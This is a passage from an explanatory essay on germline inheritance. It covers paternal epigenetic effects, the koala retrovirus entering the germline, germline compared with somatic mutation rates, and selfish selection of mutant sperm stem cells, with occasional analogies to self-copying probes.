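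Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by fertilising eggs in a dish and giving the embryos to foster mothers. A few studies have done this and found effects of diet or stress similar to those after natural mating. Others have injected RNA into fertilised eggs. *Sperm-borne small non-coding RNAs* summarises one experiment in which RNA from the sperm of males that had suffered trauma early in life produced young with changes in behaviour and metabolism like those of the males' natural offspring. In another, injecting nine microRNAs (small RNAs that reduce the output of particular genes) reproduced an altered response to stress. The doses are a serious weakness, though. *Copy number determination of sperm-borne small RNAs* describes such injections as delivering "exorbitant amounts" of small RNA, so the effects may not occur at the doses a sperm normally delivers.

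Studies also disagree about which RNAs matter. According to *A father's legacy*, injecting fragments of transfer RNA from the sperm of males on a six-month high-fat diet altered the metabolism of the offspring. Tomar and colleagues found that after two weeks of such a diet, similar fragments mostly became less common, while mitochondrial ones increased. Lin and Khan (2026), in *Obesity linked to sperm health*, report that work led by Huang Chien at National Taiwan University points instead to a microRNA called let-7. The diets and their lengths differ, so these results may all be correct, but they do not yet establish a single mechanism.

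One of the most careful tests is *Embryonic signatures of intergenerational epigenetic inheritance across paternal environments and genetic backgrounds* (Dura, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave male mice a low-protein, high-sugar diet, antibiotics or neither for six to seven weeks. They used the males' sperm to fertilise eggs from a shared pool and measured gene activity in about 150 embryos at roughly four days old. Out of more than 14,000 genes, 97 differed in activity from the controls in the antibiotic group and 244 in the diet group. Only 14 genes differed in both.

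These effects were small. The embryos differed more between experimental batches than between treatments, and in a second mouse strain the same treatments caused no significant difference in any gene. Fertilisation was less reliable in that strain and its embryos varied more, which could have hidden a weak effect. The researchers also found few changes in the small RNAs of the treated males' sperm. The father's age had a much larger effect than the treatments in both strains.

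Evidence from humans is harder to interpret. In data on more than 3,000 children, Tomar and colleagues found that those with lean mothers had about twice the odds of obesity if their father was overweight. The researchers adjusted for genetic similarity, but fathers and children also share meals and habits, and the researchers could not assign diets to fathers as they had with mice. *Strength of evidence for paternal influence on offspring epigenome* reviews 28 studies of fathers and the epigenetic marks of their children. Most of the studies had a high or very high risk of bias, and their findings overlapped little.

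A father's condition can probably affect his offspring through his sperm, at least in mice. There is much less reason to expect the effect to reach later generations, because mammals cannot renew the RNA as worms do and they erase most of the methyl groups on their DNA.

### Viruses in the germline

A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. When it infects a cell, it makes a DNA copy of those genes and inserts the copy permanently into one of the cell's chromosomes. *Contrasting segregation patterns among endogenous retroviruses across the koala population* explains that if the cell is in the germline, the animal's young can inherit the copy. Biologists call such inherited copies endogenous retroviruses. Most are remnants of infections from millions of years ago. *piRNA Defense Against Endogenous Retroviruses* notes that nobody has detected one in the human genome that can still replicate.

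The koala retrovirus (KoRV) is now entering the koala germline. It exists both as an infectious virus and as inherited DNA, and it contributes to leukaemia and lymphoma. Neumann, Tarlinton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-generational koala pedigree analysis reveals rapid changes in heritable provirus load*, studied 111 zoo koalas with known family trees, 91 of them from San Diego. The San Diego koalas averaged 72 inherited KoRV insertions each.

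Among 46 San Diego families of mother, father and joey, the researchers found 16 insertions that were in a joey but in neither parent. Fifteen were KoRV, about one for every three joeys, and one came from another retrovirus. Five of the 16 appeared again in the next generation, so at least those five were in the germline. The researchers had expected about seven to reappear, since a parent passes any one insertion to only about half of its young and the sequencing misses some.

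The family trees do not show where each new insertion came from. A virus from the koala's own body cells or from another koala may have infected a germ cell, or a copy already in the germline may have produced a new one at a different position. Only a virus from the koala's own body cells would have passed from soma to germline.

A clearer case is *gypsy*, a virus-like transposable element in fruit flies. If the cells surrounding a developing egg fail to silence it with piRNAs, *gypsy* can pass from them into the egg and insert itself into the germline's DNA.

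A permanent insertion can still die out. Of the 2,075 retroviral insertions that Neumann and colleagues found in the San Diego koalas, 714 were missing from the living animals. Most of these had been in a single koala that did not pass them on. One KoRV insertion lay inside *BCL2L1*, a gene linked to cancer. All four koalas that had this insertion died of leukaemia, and the insertion disappeared from the family tree.

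Insertions that survive can last a very long time. An older koala retrovirus, phaCin-β-like, began entering the germline up to 6.9 million years ago, and all the populations that Neumann and colleagues compared share 356 of its insertions. KoRV is much younger, but estimates of its age differ. Earlier estimates, based on mutation rates in humans and mice, dated its arrival to between 22,200 and 49,900 years ago. Neumann and colleagues measured a slower mutation rate in koalas and raised the upper limit to about 312,000 years.

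*The Trajectory of KoRV-A Evolution Indicates Initial Integration into the Koala Germline* keeps the more recent date. Its comparison of 405 wild koalas suggests that KoRV first entered the germline near Coffs Harbour, on Australia's east coast, and then accumulated about 90 insertions per genome in northern koalas in under 50,000 years. Zheng and Legione (2025), in *A high frequency of detection of koala retrovirus fragments in Victorian koalas*, found pieces of KoRV in 282 of 287 koalas from the southern state of Victoria. Earlier tests, which had made KoRV seem rare in the south, looked for a part of the virus that these pieces can lack.

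### Mutations copied from body cells

Planarians that regrow their ovaries can pass on new mutations because the cells that acquired the mutations, or their descendants, become germ cells. If a body cell instead stayed where it was, its mutation could enter the germline only if something carried a copy of the altered sequence to a germ cell and wrote it into that cell's DNA.

Small RNAs and retroviruses can each do only part of what is needed to copy a body cell's mutation into the germline. A small RNA made from a mutated gene might contain the mutation, but in the germ cell it affects the matching gene's activity without changing its sequence. A retrovirus does insert genes into the cell's DNA, but they are normally its own. In 1979 the immunologist Edward Steele proposed that retroviruses might pick up RNA from mutated immune cells and carry it to the germline. Steele and Reginald Gorczynski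 then reported that male mice with an acquired tolerance of foreign tissue passed it on to some of their young. Leslie Brent, Peter Medawar and others could not repeat the result. There is still no well-established case of an animal copying a body cell's mutation into its germline.

### Which changes can build up

For evolution to be cumulative, a change must last long enough for later changes to add to it. Retroviral insertions can last that long because they are part of the DNA. Mutations copied from body cells into germ cells would too, if such copying occurred.

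Most changes in small RNAs disappear too soon to build up over many generations. In the worm lines that Ganem and Sarkies describe, differences from the ancestor appeared within a few generations but were no more numerous after 75 generations than after 25. By generation 25, old changes were disappearing as fast as new ones arose. DNA mutations are much less likely to reverse, so they keep accumulating.

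Selection has trouble preserving such short-lived changes. Ganem and Sarkies estimate that about 80 per cent of a worm's offspring inherit a typical change in small RNAs. The chance that it survives ten generations along a single line of descent is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Now suppose that worms with the change leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as worms without it. While the change is rare, it becomes more common through inheritance only if

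0.8 × (1 + *s*) > 1,

so *s* must be greater than 0.25. Ganem and Sarkies consider even 0.1 a very strong advantage for a DNA mutation.

Advantages that large do sometimes occur. In fission yeast, epigenetic changes gave some cells resistance to caffeine. The changes persisted while caffeine was present, because cells that lost them did badly, and soon disappeared when it was removed. *Transgenerational inheritance of altered H3K27me3 in wild-type Caenorhabditis elegans* (Özdemir, Stubbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered marks on the worm's DNA-packaging proteins can also last for many generations under selection.

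Temporary changes may also affect evolution indirectly. If a change helps a population survive in a new environment, there is more time, and there are more individuals, for a DNA mutation with the same benefit to arise. In plants, the reversible loss of epigenetic marks has also allowed transposable elements to move, permanently changing the DNA.

### Whether the barrier still stands

Some biologists think the concept of a barrier is no longer useful. Allard, Bline and Le Goff (2021), in *Weismann Barrier*, observe that scientists rarely define the term and treat contrary evidence as an exception or a leak. They argue that the concept presents germ cells as fixed and self-sufficient, although the surrounding tissue and the wider environment help control what those cells become and do. In their view, the concept draws attention away from the interactions that biologists most need to study.

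This is a good objection to the idea that germ cells are isolated from the body, but a weaker one to the claim that mutations in body cells do not enter the germline's DNA. Worm RNAs and mouse diets affect how genes work in later generations, but nothing in the experiments suggests that either copies mutations from the body into the germline. Ganem and Sarkies do not set out to defend the barrier, but their conclusion that epigenetic changes alone rarely drive lasting evolution in animals supports this narrower version of it.

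The claim has to be narrow because retroviruses can add new sequences to the germline's DNA, as they are still doing in koalas. A probe that accepted design data from other probes could be open to something similar. But a virus adds its own genes, regardless of which mutations the koala's body has acquired. In animals that set their germ cells aside early and do not replace them, mutations acquired by the body still almost always die with it. Most of the mutations these animals inherit must therefore arise within the germline itself.

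## How few and accurate copies limit inherited mutations

Germline mutations come from copying errors and from damage between divisions, so the number of new mutations in an egg or sperm depends on how many divisions led to it, how accurate they were, and how much damage became permanent along the way:

*m* = (*n* × *c*) + (*t* × *d*)

Here *m* is the number of new mutations per base pair, which is one position in the DNA, with a letter on each strand. The lineage of cells from the parent's own fertilised egg to the gamete goes through *n* divisions, and each adds *c* mutations per base pair. The lineage lasts *t* years, and damage adds *d* mutations per base pair each year. An animal can keep *m* low by having few germline divisions, copying accurately, avoiding or repairing damage, or reproducing young.

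Both rates change as the germline develops, so a fuller equation adds up separate totals for each stage. *Interpreting the Dependence of Mutation Rates on Age and Time* (Gao, Wyman and colleagues, 2016) does this for copying errors and shows that some damage also belongs in the first term. If a cell repairs damage quickly, it has about the same small number of damaged letters each time it divides, and each division turns some of them into mutations. These mutations build up with the number of divisions, as copying errors do.

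Other damage adds mutations over time, regardless of how often the cell divides. The model in *The clock-like accumulation of germline and somatic mutations* (Spisak, de Manuel and colleagues, 2024) includes the case where a cell cuts out a damaged DNA letter but fills the gap with the wrong one. The resulting mutation can become permanent even if the cell never divides again.

### Divisions leading to an egg or a sperm

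In humans, the cells that will become eggs finish copying their DNA before birth, so about 31 divisions lead to an egg whether the mother is 20 or 40. Men keep making sperm, so the number of divisions leading to a sperm rises with the father's age. *What is the human germline mutation rate?*, by Padilla-Iglesias and Majic, reports 34 divisions before sperm production begins. After that, stem cells in the testis divide about every 16 days, or 23 times a year, and five more divisions lead from a stem cell to a sperm.

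| Age of parent | Divisions leading to an egg | Divisions leading to a sperm | Ratio of sperm to egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puberty | 31 | 34 | 1 |
| 20 | 31 | about 200 | 6 |
| 30 | 31 | 429 | 14 |
| 40 | 31 | 659 | 21 |

A child of 30-year-old parents therefore inherits a set of chromosomes with a copy depth of 31 from the mother and a set with a copy depth of 429 from the father, nearly all of it added after his puberty.

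### Accuracy in the germline and in body cells

In *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice*, Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017) directly compared the two rates for the first time. For the germline, they looked for single-letter changes in children's genomes that neither parent had. They found about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per base pair, or 12 per billion. They divided this by the number of cell divisions leading to the father's sperm, which they worked out from his age, and got about 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ mutations per base pair per division.

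To measure the mutation rate in the body, the researchers used fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, from the skin of a six-year-old boy. They sequenced six single cells and four colonies, each grown from one cell. They counted a change as a somatic mutation if it was missing from the bulk of the boy's cells. The cells had about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per base pair. The researchers estimated that each had been through about 107 divisions: 45 to build a body of 37 trillion cells, 36.5 to replace lost skin cells, and 25 in the laboratory dish. That gives 2.66 × 10⁻⁹ mutations per base pair per division, about 80 times the germline rate.

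The estimate of 107 divisions is rough, but a mistake in it could not explain the gap. The fibroblasts would have needed more than 8,000 divisions for the two rates to be equal.

The equation shows how much accuracy can matter. If we ignore the damage term for the moment, 360 divisions at the germline rate give

360 × 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per base pair.

This matches the number found in children, as it must, because Milholland and colleagues calculated the rate from that number. The more informative sum is for a germline that copied its DNA as badly as the fibroblasts did. Even with only 45 divisions, it would pass on

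45 × 2.66 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ mutations per base pair,

or ten times as many from an eighth of the divisions.

The 80-fold gap depends on treating every inherited mutation as if it came through sperm. *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans* (Lindsay, Rahbari and colleagues, 2019) reports nearly the same number of mutations per generation but a higher rate per division, 5.67 × 10⁻¹¹. Together, these figures imply about 215 divisions per generation, roughly the average of the counts for eggs and sperm. With this higher rate, the gap falls to 47-fold.

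Newer sequencing suggests that the difference is even smaller. In *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a method that reads both strands of each DNA molecule and accepts a mutation only if it appears on both. This removes most sequencing mistakes, which would otherwise outnumber the few real mutations in a sperm. They analysed 81 semen samples from 57 men and 119 blood samples from 63 men, aged 22 to 83.

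Sperm gained 1.67 substitutions (single-letter changes) per year of the man's age. Blood cells gained 19.9 per year, but they have two sets of chromosomes and a sperm has one, so the rate per set was about six times higher in blood. When Neville and colleagues compared each man's blood with his own sperm, the difference ranged from 4.2-fold to 11.5-fold and averaged 7.6-fold.

The gap is smaller partly because Neville and colleagues measured mutations per year rather than per division. If sperm stem cells divide 23 times a year, 1.67 substitutions a year is one for every 14 divisions. A body cell that gained mutations at the same yearly rate but divided once a year would look 23 times less accurate per division, even if both cells copied DNA equally well.

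The choice of unit can't be the whole explanation, though. At the rate in adult blood, a cell would gain about 120 substitutions in six years, but the boy's fibroblasts had about 850. These cells came from a different tissue in a growing child and had been grown in culture. Milholland and colleagues also had to correct for false positives, which they estimated at 30 per cent.

Chuma, Kanatsu-Shinohara and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic stability of mouse spermatogonial stem cells in vitro*, avoided some of these problems by growing and sequencing two kinds of mouse cell in similar ways. They compared sperm stem cells with descendants of sperm stem cells that had spontaneously reverted to a state like that of an early embryo. They started cultures from single cells, let them double 100 times, and then looked for new mutations. The sperm stem cells gained 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per base per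 doubling and the reverted cells 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, nearly five times as many. The reverted cells were not ordinary body cells, and the two kinds needed somewhat different culture conditions. Still, the result suggests that a cell's mutation rate can change a good deal when its state changes, even with the same inherited genes.

Body cells may not use all of their capacity for DNA repair. Hahn, Peña-Garcia and Wang, in *The "faulty male" hypothesis*, point to DREAM, a group of proteins that represses DNA repair in body tissues. In work they cite, blocking DREAM lowered the mutation rate in those tissues to roughly the germline's.

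The germline has the lower mutation rate in all of these comparisons. But the 80-fold figure probably overstates how much better it protects its DNA, and a five- to tenfold difference has stronger support.

### Damage between divisions

Children of older fathers inherit more mutations. *The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* gives about 35 mutations from a father in his early twenties and about 70 from one in his early forties. For decades most geneticists took this increase, and the fact that fathers pass on more mutations than mothers, as evidence that copying errors cause most germline mutations. However, an older father's germline has also had more time to suffer damage.

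The two explanations predict different ratios of fathers' mutations to mothers'. If copying errors dominate, the ratio should be close to 1 at puberty and then rise steeply, because only the father's germ cells are still dividing. *Overlooked roles of DNA damage and maternal age* (Gao, Moorjani and colleagues, 2019) tested this with data from 1,548 Icelandic families. In the 719 families where the parents were of similar age, fathers contributed three to four mutations for every one from the mother, and the ratio did not change detectably as parents got older. The paper estimated that the ratio was already about 3 at puberty.

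Boys' germ cells might divide more often before puberty than biologists think, or make more errors per division. Gao and colleagues accept that either could explain the high ratio at puberty. But for the ratio to stay steady afterwards, copying errors in the father's dividing cells would have to increase in step with mutations in the mother's eggs, which do not divide. A simpler explanation is that damage adds mutations at a fairly constant rate in each sex, with a higher rate in males.

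The most direct evidence that DNA damage causes inherited mutations comes from eggs. *New observations on maternal age effect on germline de novo mutations* reports, from 693 families, that a child has about 0.5 more mutations for each extra year of the mother's age. Eggs do not copy their DNA during those years, so copying errors in the egg cannot be the cause. In *A paternal bias in germline mutation is widespread in amniotes*, de Manuel, Wu and colleagues (2022) conclude that damage accounts for at least half of the mutations from mothers of typical age. Some of these mutations may appear only after fertilisation, if older eggs are worse at repairing DNA in the new embryo.

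The number of mutations in an egg is also hard to explain by copying alone. At 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ mutations per base pair per division, 31 divisions would put about three mutations into the egg's three billion base pairs, but mothers contribute about 15. Early divisions may account for some of the excess. Lindsay and colleagues found that the first division contributing to the embryo adds more mutations than any later one, and that divisions of human sperm stem cells add the fewest. But sperm stem cells divide every couple of weeks, which leaves little time for damage between divisions, so their low rate per division need not mean that they copy DNA unusually well.

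Different causes of mutation also tend to produce different patterns of change, called signatures. Spisak and colleagues compared two signatures, SBS1 and SBS5, across cell types. SBS1 consists mainly of C changing to T where the C carries a methyl group and is followed by a G. It builds up quickly in rapidly dividing cells, such as those lining the gut, but does not detectably increase with age in neurons, which do not divide. SBS5 is a more varied mixture of changes and increases with age in every cell type they examined, including neurons and eggs. Neville and colleagues attributed 84 per cent of the substitutions in sperm to SBS5 and 16 per cent to SBS1.

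SBS1 may track cell divisions even though it begins as damage, because a methylated C can break down into a T without any copying and the change may then become permanent at the next division. We therefore can't just count SBS5 as damage and SBS1 as copying errors. Researchers also worked out these signatures from tumours, so the signatures may not fit germ cells perfectly. Still, the large share of SBS5 suggests that most mutations in sperm build up with time rather than with the number of divisions.

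Comparisons between species mostly suggest that counts of cell divisions are poor predictors of inherited mutation patterns. *A comparison of humans and baboons* reports neither the stronger effect of the father's age in baboons nor the larger excess of fathers' mutations in humans that the division counts predict. Hahn and colleagues describe similar evidence from grizzly bears. Hibernating species make little or no sperm for much of the year, yet the excess of fathers' mutations in these bears is as large as in species that do not hibernate.

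De Manuel and colleagues estimated the ratio of mutations inherited from fathers to those inherited from mothers in 42 species of mammals, birds and snakes, and found values between about 1 and 4. In mammals, the ratio was higher in species that reproduce later in life, which had seemed to support copying errors as the cause. They show that DNA damage could produce the same trend. If both sexes gain mutations at equal rates early in development and males gain them faster afterwards, animals that reproduce later spend more of their lives in the phase when males gain them faster.

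Changes in the length of microsatellites, short sequences repeated many times in a row, are among the best candidates for copying errors because the copying machinery can slip on them. The usual counts of cell divisions leading to sperm predict that a 50-year-old father should pass on nearly six times as many of these changes as a teenager. *Elevated germline mutation rate in teenage fathers* reports only 1.3 times as many, though with a wide margin of error (0.7 to 2.7). The study attributes the difference to many stem cells in the testis being dormant, which would mean the usual counts are much too high. But copying errors may not be the only source of these changes, since *Sequence variants affecting the genome-wide rate of germline microsatellite mutations* reports that the changes also become more common with the mother's age.

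Mutation counts in eggs and sperm weaken the argument that the germline stays accurate mainly because it makes few copies. In 30-year-old parents, an egg has been through one fourteenth as many divisions as a sperm, by the usual counts, but has about a quarter to a third as many new mutations. Making fewer copies probably reduces mutations, but much less than proportionally. Like an egg that waits 30 years, a stored master design needs protection and repair even when it isn't being copied.

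### Why selection does not keep improving accuracy

Genes encode the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, so selection can improve these enzymes. Mutations that affect an animal's survival or fertility are usually harmful, and a gene variant that lowers the mutation rate spares its carriers' descendants some of that harm. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis as one explanation for why this process stops. He argues that each improvement brings a smaller benefit than the last, until the benefit is too small for selection to outweigh genetic drift.

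As a rough rule, selection can reliably favour a variant only if its advantage exceeds 1/(2*N*ₑ). *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which genetic drift would be as strong as in the real one. Suppose that cutting the mutation rate by a tenth at first gives an advantage of 1 in 1,000, and that the advantage shrinks in proportion to the rate. Once the rate has fallen to a hundredth of its original level, another cut of a tenth gives an advantage of only 1 in 100,000. If *N*ₑ is 10,000, drift outweighs any advantage much below 1 in 20,000, so selection will already have stopped improving accuracy. If *N*ₑ is a million, the threshold is 1 in 2 million, so selection can still improve accuracy further.

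Drift can also make copying less accurate, because variants that slightly raise the mutation rate can become common by chance in a small population. The hypothesis therefore predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller effective populations.

Padilla-Iglesias and Majic describe how Lucie Bergeron and others tested this prediction by measuring mutation rates in families from 68 vertebrate species. Species with smaller effective populations did have more mutations per generation. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that generation time accounted for the whole effect. Species with small populations tend to reproduce later, which gives each generation more time to acquire mutations. The pattern could therefore arise even if selection were equally good at improving accuracy in every species.

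Selection can also change the mutation rate only if there are inherited differences in that rate. In the two largest human family studies, these differences accounted for almost none of the variation in the number of new mutations. The hypothesis could still hold, because selection may have used up most of the useful variation long ago. But Padilla-Iglesias and Majic note that mutation rates may also change slowly because suitable variants rarely arise.

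Another explanation is that more accurate copying takes more time and energy, so selection may stop favoring greater accuracy once the benefit no longer outweighs these demands. Experiments support this well in viruses and bacteria, but it is less certain in animals and plants. The drift barrier remains a plausible explanation for why animals still make copying errors, though the comparison of vertebrates supports it less strongly than it first appeared to.

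### New mutations in each child

Lindsay and colleagues estimate that a child inherits about 71 new single-letter mutations in the six billion base pairs of its two sets of chromosomes, while a mouse inherits about 20. The mouse inherits fewer, despite a higher mutation rate per cell division, because far fewer divisions separate one generation from the next. But mice reproduce so much sooner that their germline gains mutations about 13 times as fast per year as ours.

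The human figure is approximate. Padilla-Iglesias and Majic describe how five laboratories analysed the same sequencing data from a family of rhesus macaques and produced estimates of the mutation rate that differed by more than a factor of two. Family studies also tend to miss mutations that arise very early in a parent's development. Such a mutation can be in the parent's blood as well as in the germ cells, so it looks as if the parent inherited it. Missing these mutations probably lowers most estimates by 5 to 10 per cent.

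At a mutation rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per base pair, each set of three billion base pairs gains around 36 mutations per generation. Along a single line of descent, ignoring selection, the total is about 3,600 after 100 generations. With the fibroblasts' error rate and only 45 divisions per generation, the total would be about 36,000.

Every human child has about 70 new mutations. Most have little or no effect, and selection removes many of the harmful ones, although a few spread within the testis because they help the cells that carry them. The germline slows heritable drift but does not stop it, because there is no original sequence from which to correct mutations. Each generation starts from the sequence it inherited, including earlier mutations.

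## Selection among germ cells inside the protected lineage

Copying errors and damage create new mutations in the germline, but selection also affects how many sperm carry each one. The stem cells in a man's testes keep dividing for decades. If a mutation makes one of them produce more stem cells than its neighbours, its descendants take up a growing share of the testis, and more of the man's sperm carry the mutation. Keeping the germline apart from the rest of the body does not prevent this, because all the competing cells are inside the germline.

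### How a mutation spreads along the testis

Sperm develop in seminiferous tubules, tightly coiled tubes that can be 80 centimetres long. When a stem cell in a tubule divides, one daughter cell usually remains a stem cell and the other goes on to produce sperm. The number of stem cells therefore stays about the same, and a mutation with no effect on the cell remains in a single line of stem cells.

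Qin, Calabrese and colleagues (2007), in *The Molecular Anatomy of Spontaneous Germline Mutations in Human Testes*, modelled what happens when a mutation slightly changes this pattern:

1. The mutation arises in one stem cell of an adult man.
2. The cell mostly divides as before, but about once in every hundred divisions both daughters remain stem cells.
3. The daughters stay close together and inherit the mutation, so a patch of mutant stem cells grows along the tubule.
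4. Every cell in the patch also produces sperm, so the share of sperm with the mutation rises as the man ages.

If *p* is the chance that both daughters remain stem cells, one mutant cell has on average (1 + *p*)ⁿ stem-cell descendants after *n* rounds of division. At 23 divisions a year, 30 years is 690 rounds. With *p* = 0.01, that gives 1.01⁶⁹⁰, or about 960 stem cells. Mutations that arise later have less time to spread, but all 690 rounds together still produce about 140 times as many mutant cells as they would without selection.

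Qin and colleagues tried to explain Apert syndrome, in which the bones of a baby's skull fuse too early and the fingers and toes are joined. A single-letter change in the gene *FGFR2* causes about two-thirds of cases and is 100 to 1,000 times as common as normal mutation rates predict. This could be because the letter mutates unusually easily, which would scatter mutant cells throughout the testis, or because selection favors mutant germ cells, which would concentrate them in patches.

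The researchers cut up four testes from two men and measured how common the mutation was in each piece. About 95 per cent of the mutant DNA came from a few pieces that held 2.6 to 5.7 per cent of each testis's DNA. When they simulated a site that mutates easily, the mutant cells were spread almost evenly. Another mutation, at a different site, probably has no effect on the cell, and it formed no patches in the two testes where they looked for it.

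A mutation early in life could also produce a patch, because the germ cells are still multiplying then and one mutant cell can have many descendants. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2012), in *Positive Selection for New Disease Mutations in the Human Germline*, tested this explanation by examining 14 testes for a mutation that causes an aggressive inherited thyroid cancer. The mutation was almost absent in men aged 19 to 23, but all six testes from men aged 36 to 68 had patches, so the patches must grow during adulthood. Three of the five testes from men aged 75 to 80 had very few mutant cells, which the researchers attribute to stem cells dying in old age.

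Choi and colleagues also considered genetic drift among the stem cells. If any stem cell, mutant or not, sometimes leaves two stem cells and sometimes none, some lines would spread by chance. Even with as much of this random turnover as the model allowed, the simulated patches did not match the real ones.

The evidence is weaker for some other mutations. *Exploring FGFR3 Mutations in the Male Germline* reports that random turnover could explain the pattern for three mutations in a related gene. In *Functional robustness of adult spermatogonial stem cells after induction of hyperactive Hras*, Yamada, Cai and colleagues (2019) gave some mouse germ cells a type of mutation thought to spread in men. These cells did not increase significantly relative to their normal neighbours over a year, but a year may be too short to detect a small advantage. With *p* = 0.01, a year of divisions at the human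 rate would enlarge a patch by only about a quarter.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Apert syndrome is about 20 times as common among children of fathers over 50 as among children of fathers under 24. Qin and colleagues calculated that *p* would need to be about 0.004 to produce that increase, less than half the value that best fitted the data from the testes. At that lower value, one mutant cell would become about 16 cells over 690 rounds, instead of 960.

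### Finding selection across the genome

Researchers can map a mutation in the testis only if they already know which one to look for. To search more widely, Neville and colleagues used the 81 semen samples from their 2025 study, which came from men aged 24 to 75. They sequenced 263 cancer-related genes in all the samples and nearly all protein-coding genes in 38 of them. They found more than 35,000 mutations in protein-coding DNA.

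Almost all the mutations appeared in only one DNA molecule in a sample, so the researchers could not measure the spread of each mutation separately. They instead compared two kinds of mutation across many sperm. A synonymous mutation changes a DNA letter without changing the protein, so it should rarely affect how well a stem cell competes. A nonsynonymous mutation changes the protein and may affect it. The dN/dS ratio compares how common the two kinds are, after allowing for how often each should arise:

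dN/dS = (nonsynonymous observed ÷ expected) ÷ (synonymous observed ÷ expected)

We would expect a ratio of 1 without selection. A ratio above 1 suggests that some changes to proteins help the stem cells that carry them.

Across all the genes, the ratio was 1.07 (margin of error 1.04 to 1.10), meaning there were about 107 nonsynonymous mutations for every 100 expected. The extra seven are about 6.5 per cent of the total, so roughly that share of the nonsynonymous mutations had helped stem cells spread. The ratio was 1.25 for the genes most active during sperm production and 0.98 for genes that are inactive then, a difference that selection among sperm-producing cells should cause. The ratio was also higher in older men, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

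Biologists had previously linked 13 genes to selection among germ cells, all through mutations that make a protein more active. Most of those genes belong to the RAS-MAPK pathway, a chain of proteins that relays signals for cells to grow and divide. Neville and colleagues found 40 genes under selection, 31 of them new. In 30 of the 31 new genes, mutations that disable the protein were unusually common. A stem cell can therefore also gain an advantage by losing a protein, such as one that restrains growth.

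Most of the 40 genes are linked to developmental disorders or inherited cancers. Neville and colleagues estimated that 2 per cent of sperm from 30-year-olds, 3 to 5 per cent from men over 50, and 4.5 per cent from 70-year-olds carry a mutation likely to cause disease. Without selection, they would have expected 0.73 per cent at age 30 and 1.6 per cent at age 70.

Known driver mutations, which help a cell multiply, explain only part of the excess. On average, 3.3 per cent of the men's sperm had a likely disease-causing mutation. The normal mutation rate accounted for 1.2 percentage points of this and known drivers for 1.1. The other 1.0 is unexplained, though some of it may come from driver genes that researchers have not yet identified.

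These figures are not the chance that a child will have a disorder, because some mutant sperm may be unable to fertilise an egg, some embryos with these mutations die before birth, and most fathers are younger than the men in the study. Maher, Ralph and colleagues (2018), in *Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes*, point to a further limit on the most extreme mutations. Tubules whose stem cells carry strongly cancer-causing mutations contain fewer maturing sperm cells, so a mutation can spread among stem cells and still reach few children.

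### Fathers of affected children

Selection among germ cells in the testes seems to be a normal part of ageing, and does not seem unusually strong in men whose children have disorders caused by new mutations. Neville, Neuser and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, studied sperm from 127 such fathers. The share of sperm with a known driver mutation rose from 0.35 per cent at age 30 to 2.0 per cent at 60, closely matching the increase in 36 other men.

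Thirteen of the fathers had a child whose disorder came from a likely driver mutation. The researchers couldn't find the child's mutation in the father's samples in any of these cases, although they found some of the same mutations in other fathers. Even after spreading, a driver mutation may be in fewer than one in a thousand of a man's sperm. The total share of sperm with a driver mutation is much higher because many different ones spread at the same time.

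Six fathers had an unusually high risk of passing on a particular disease-causing mutation, which was in 0.7 to 14.8 per cent of their sperm. These mutations arose when the fathers were embryos, which is why many of their germ cells inherited them without any selection.

Neville, Neuser and colleagues estimated that such early mutations made up 8 per cent of the disease-causing mutations in the fathers' sperm, and that known drivers made up 18 per cent. The other 74 per cent were rare mutations that mostly build up with age. Although the estimate extrapolates from 220 genes to all protein-coding genes, it suggests that selection causes a substantial minority of the risk.

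### From one man's sperm to the population

Seplyarskiy, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Hotspots of human mutation point to clonal expansions in spermatogonia*, looked for the same process in children, using data from 54,715 families with a child who had a rare condition. A mutation that causes a disorder will naturally be common among affected children, so they calculated how large this effect could be:

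P(mutation | disorder) ÷ P(mutation) = P(disorder | mutation) ÷ P(disorder) ≤ 1 ÷ P(disorder)

For example, suppose a disorder affects 1 in 100 children. Even if every child with the mutation has the disorder, the mutation can be at most 100 times as common among affected children as among all children. Anything beyond that needs another explanation, such as selection in the testes.

With this test and others, they identified 40 candidate genes. Eleven of these also showed clear evidence of selection in the 2025 sperm study. The remaining candidates also had more disabling mutations in sperm than expected, so the overlap is probably limited because each gene had few mutations. In sperm, disabling mutations in the candidate genes were about 17 times as common as expected, and the activating mutations they identified were about 500 times as common.

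Selection usually works against these mutations once they reach children. If a mutation reduces the number of offspring its carriers have by a fraction *s*, its frequency in the population settles at roughly

*c* × *u* ÷ *s*,

where *u* is the normal mutation rate and *c* is how many times more common selection in the testis makes the mutation in sperm. If *c* is 17, the mutation will be about 17 times as common in the population as it would otherwise have been.

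Neville and colleagues' 2025 study found signs of both kinds of selection. Of 31 genes with an excess of disabling mutations in sperm, 27 had fewer of these mutations than expected in a large database of people's genomes, evidently because selection against carriers had removed many of them. The other four had more than expected, probably because the mutations harm carriers too little to be removed as quickly as the testes supply new ones.

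*The impact of paternal age on new mutations and disease* describes the same trade-off. Mutations that spread strongly in the testis tend to cause severe disorders, so families rarely pass them on for many generations. Mutations with a weaker effect on stem cells are each less common in sperm, but they may cause milder problems and last longer, so they could contribute more to heritable drift.

Isolating germ cells from the body removes one source of inherited change, but competition among the germ cells can still cause it. In the 2025 sperm study, smoking and drinking were associated with more mutations in men's blood but had no detectable effect on their sperm. Mutant stem cells still spread in the testes. A probe would have a similar problem if it repeatedly recopied many versions of its master and a change could make one version more likely to be copied. Copying every version equally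 often, or keeping only one, would prevent this competition.

### Sorting mitochondria in the ovary

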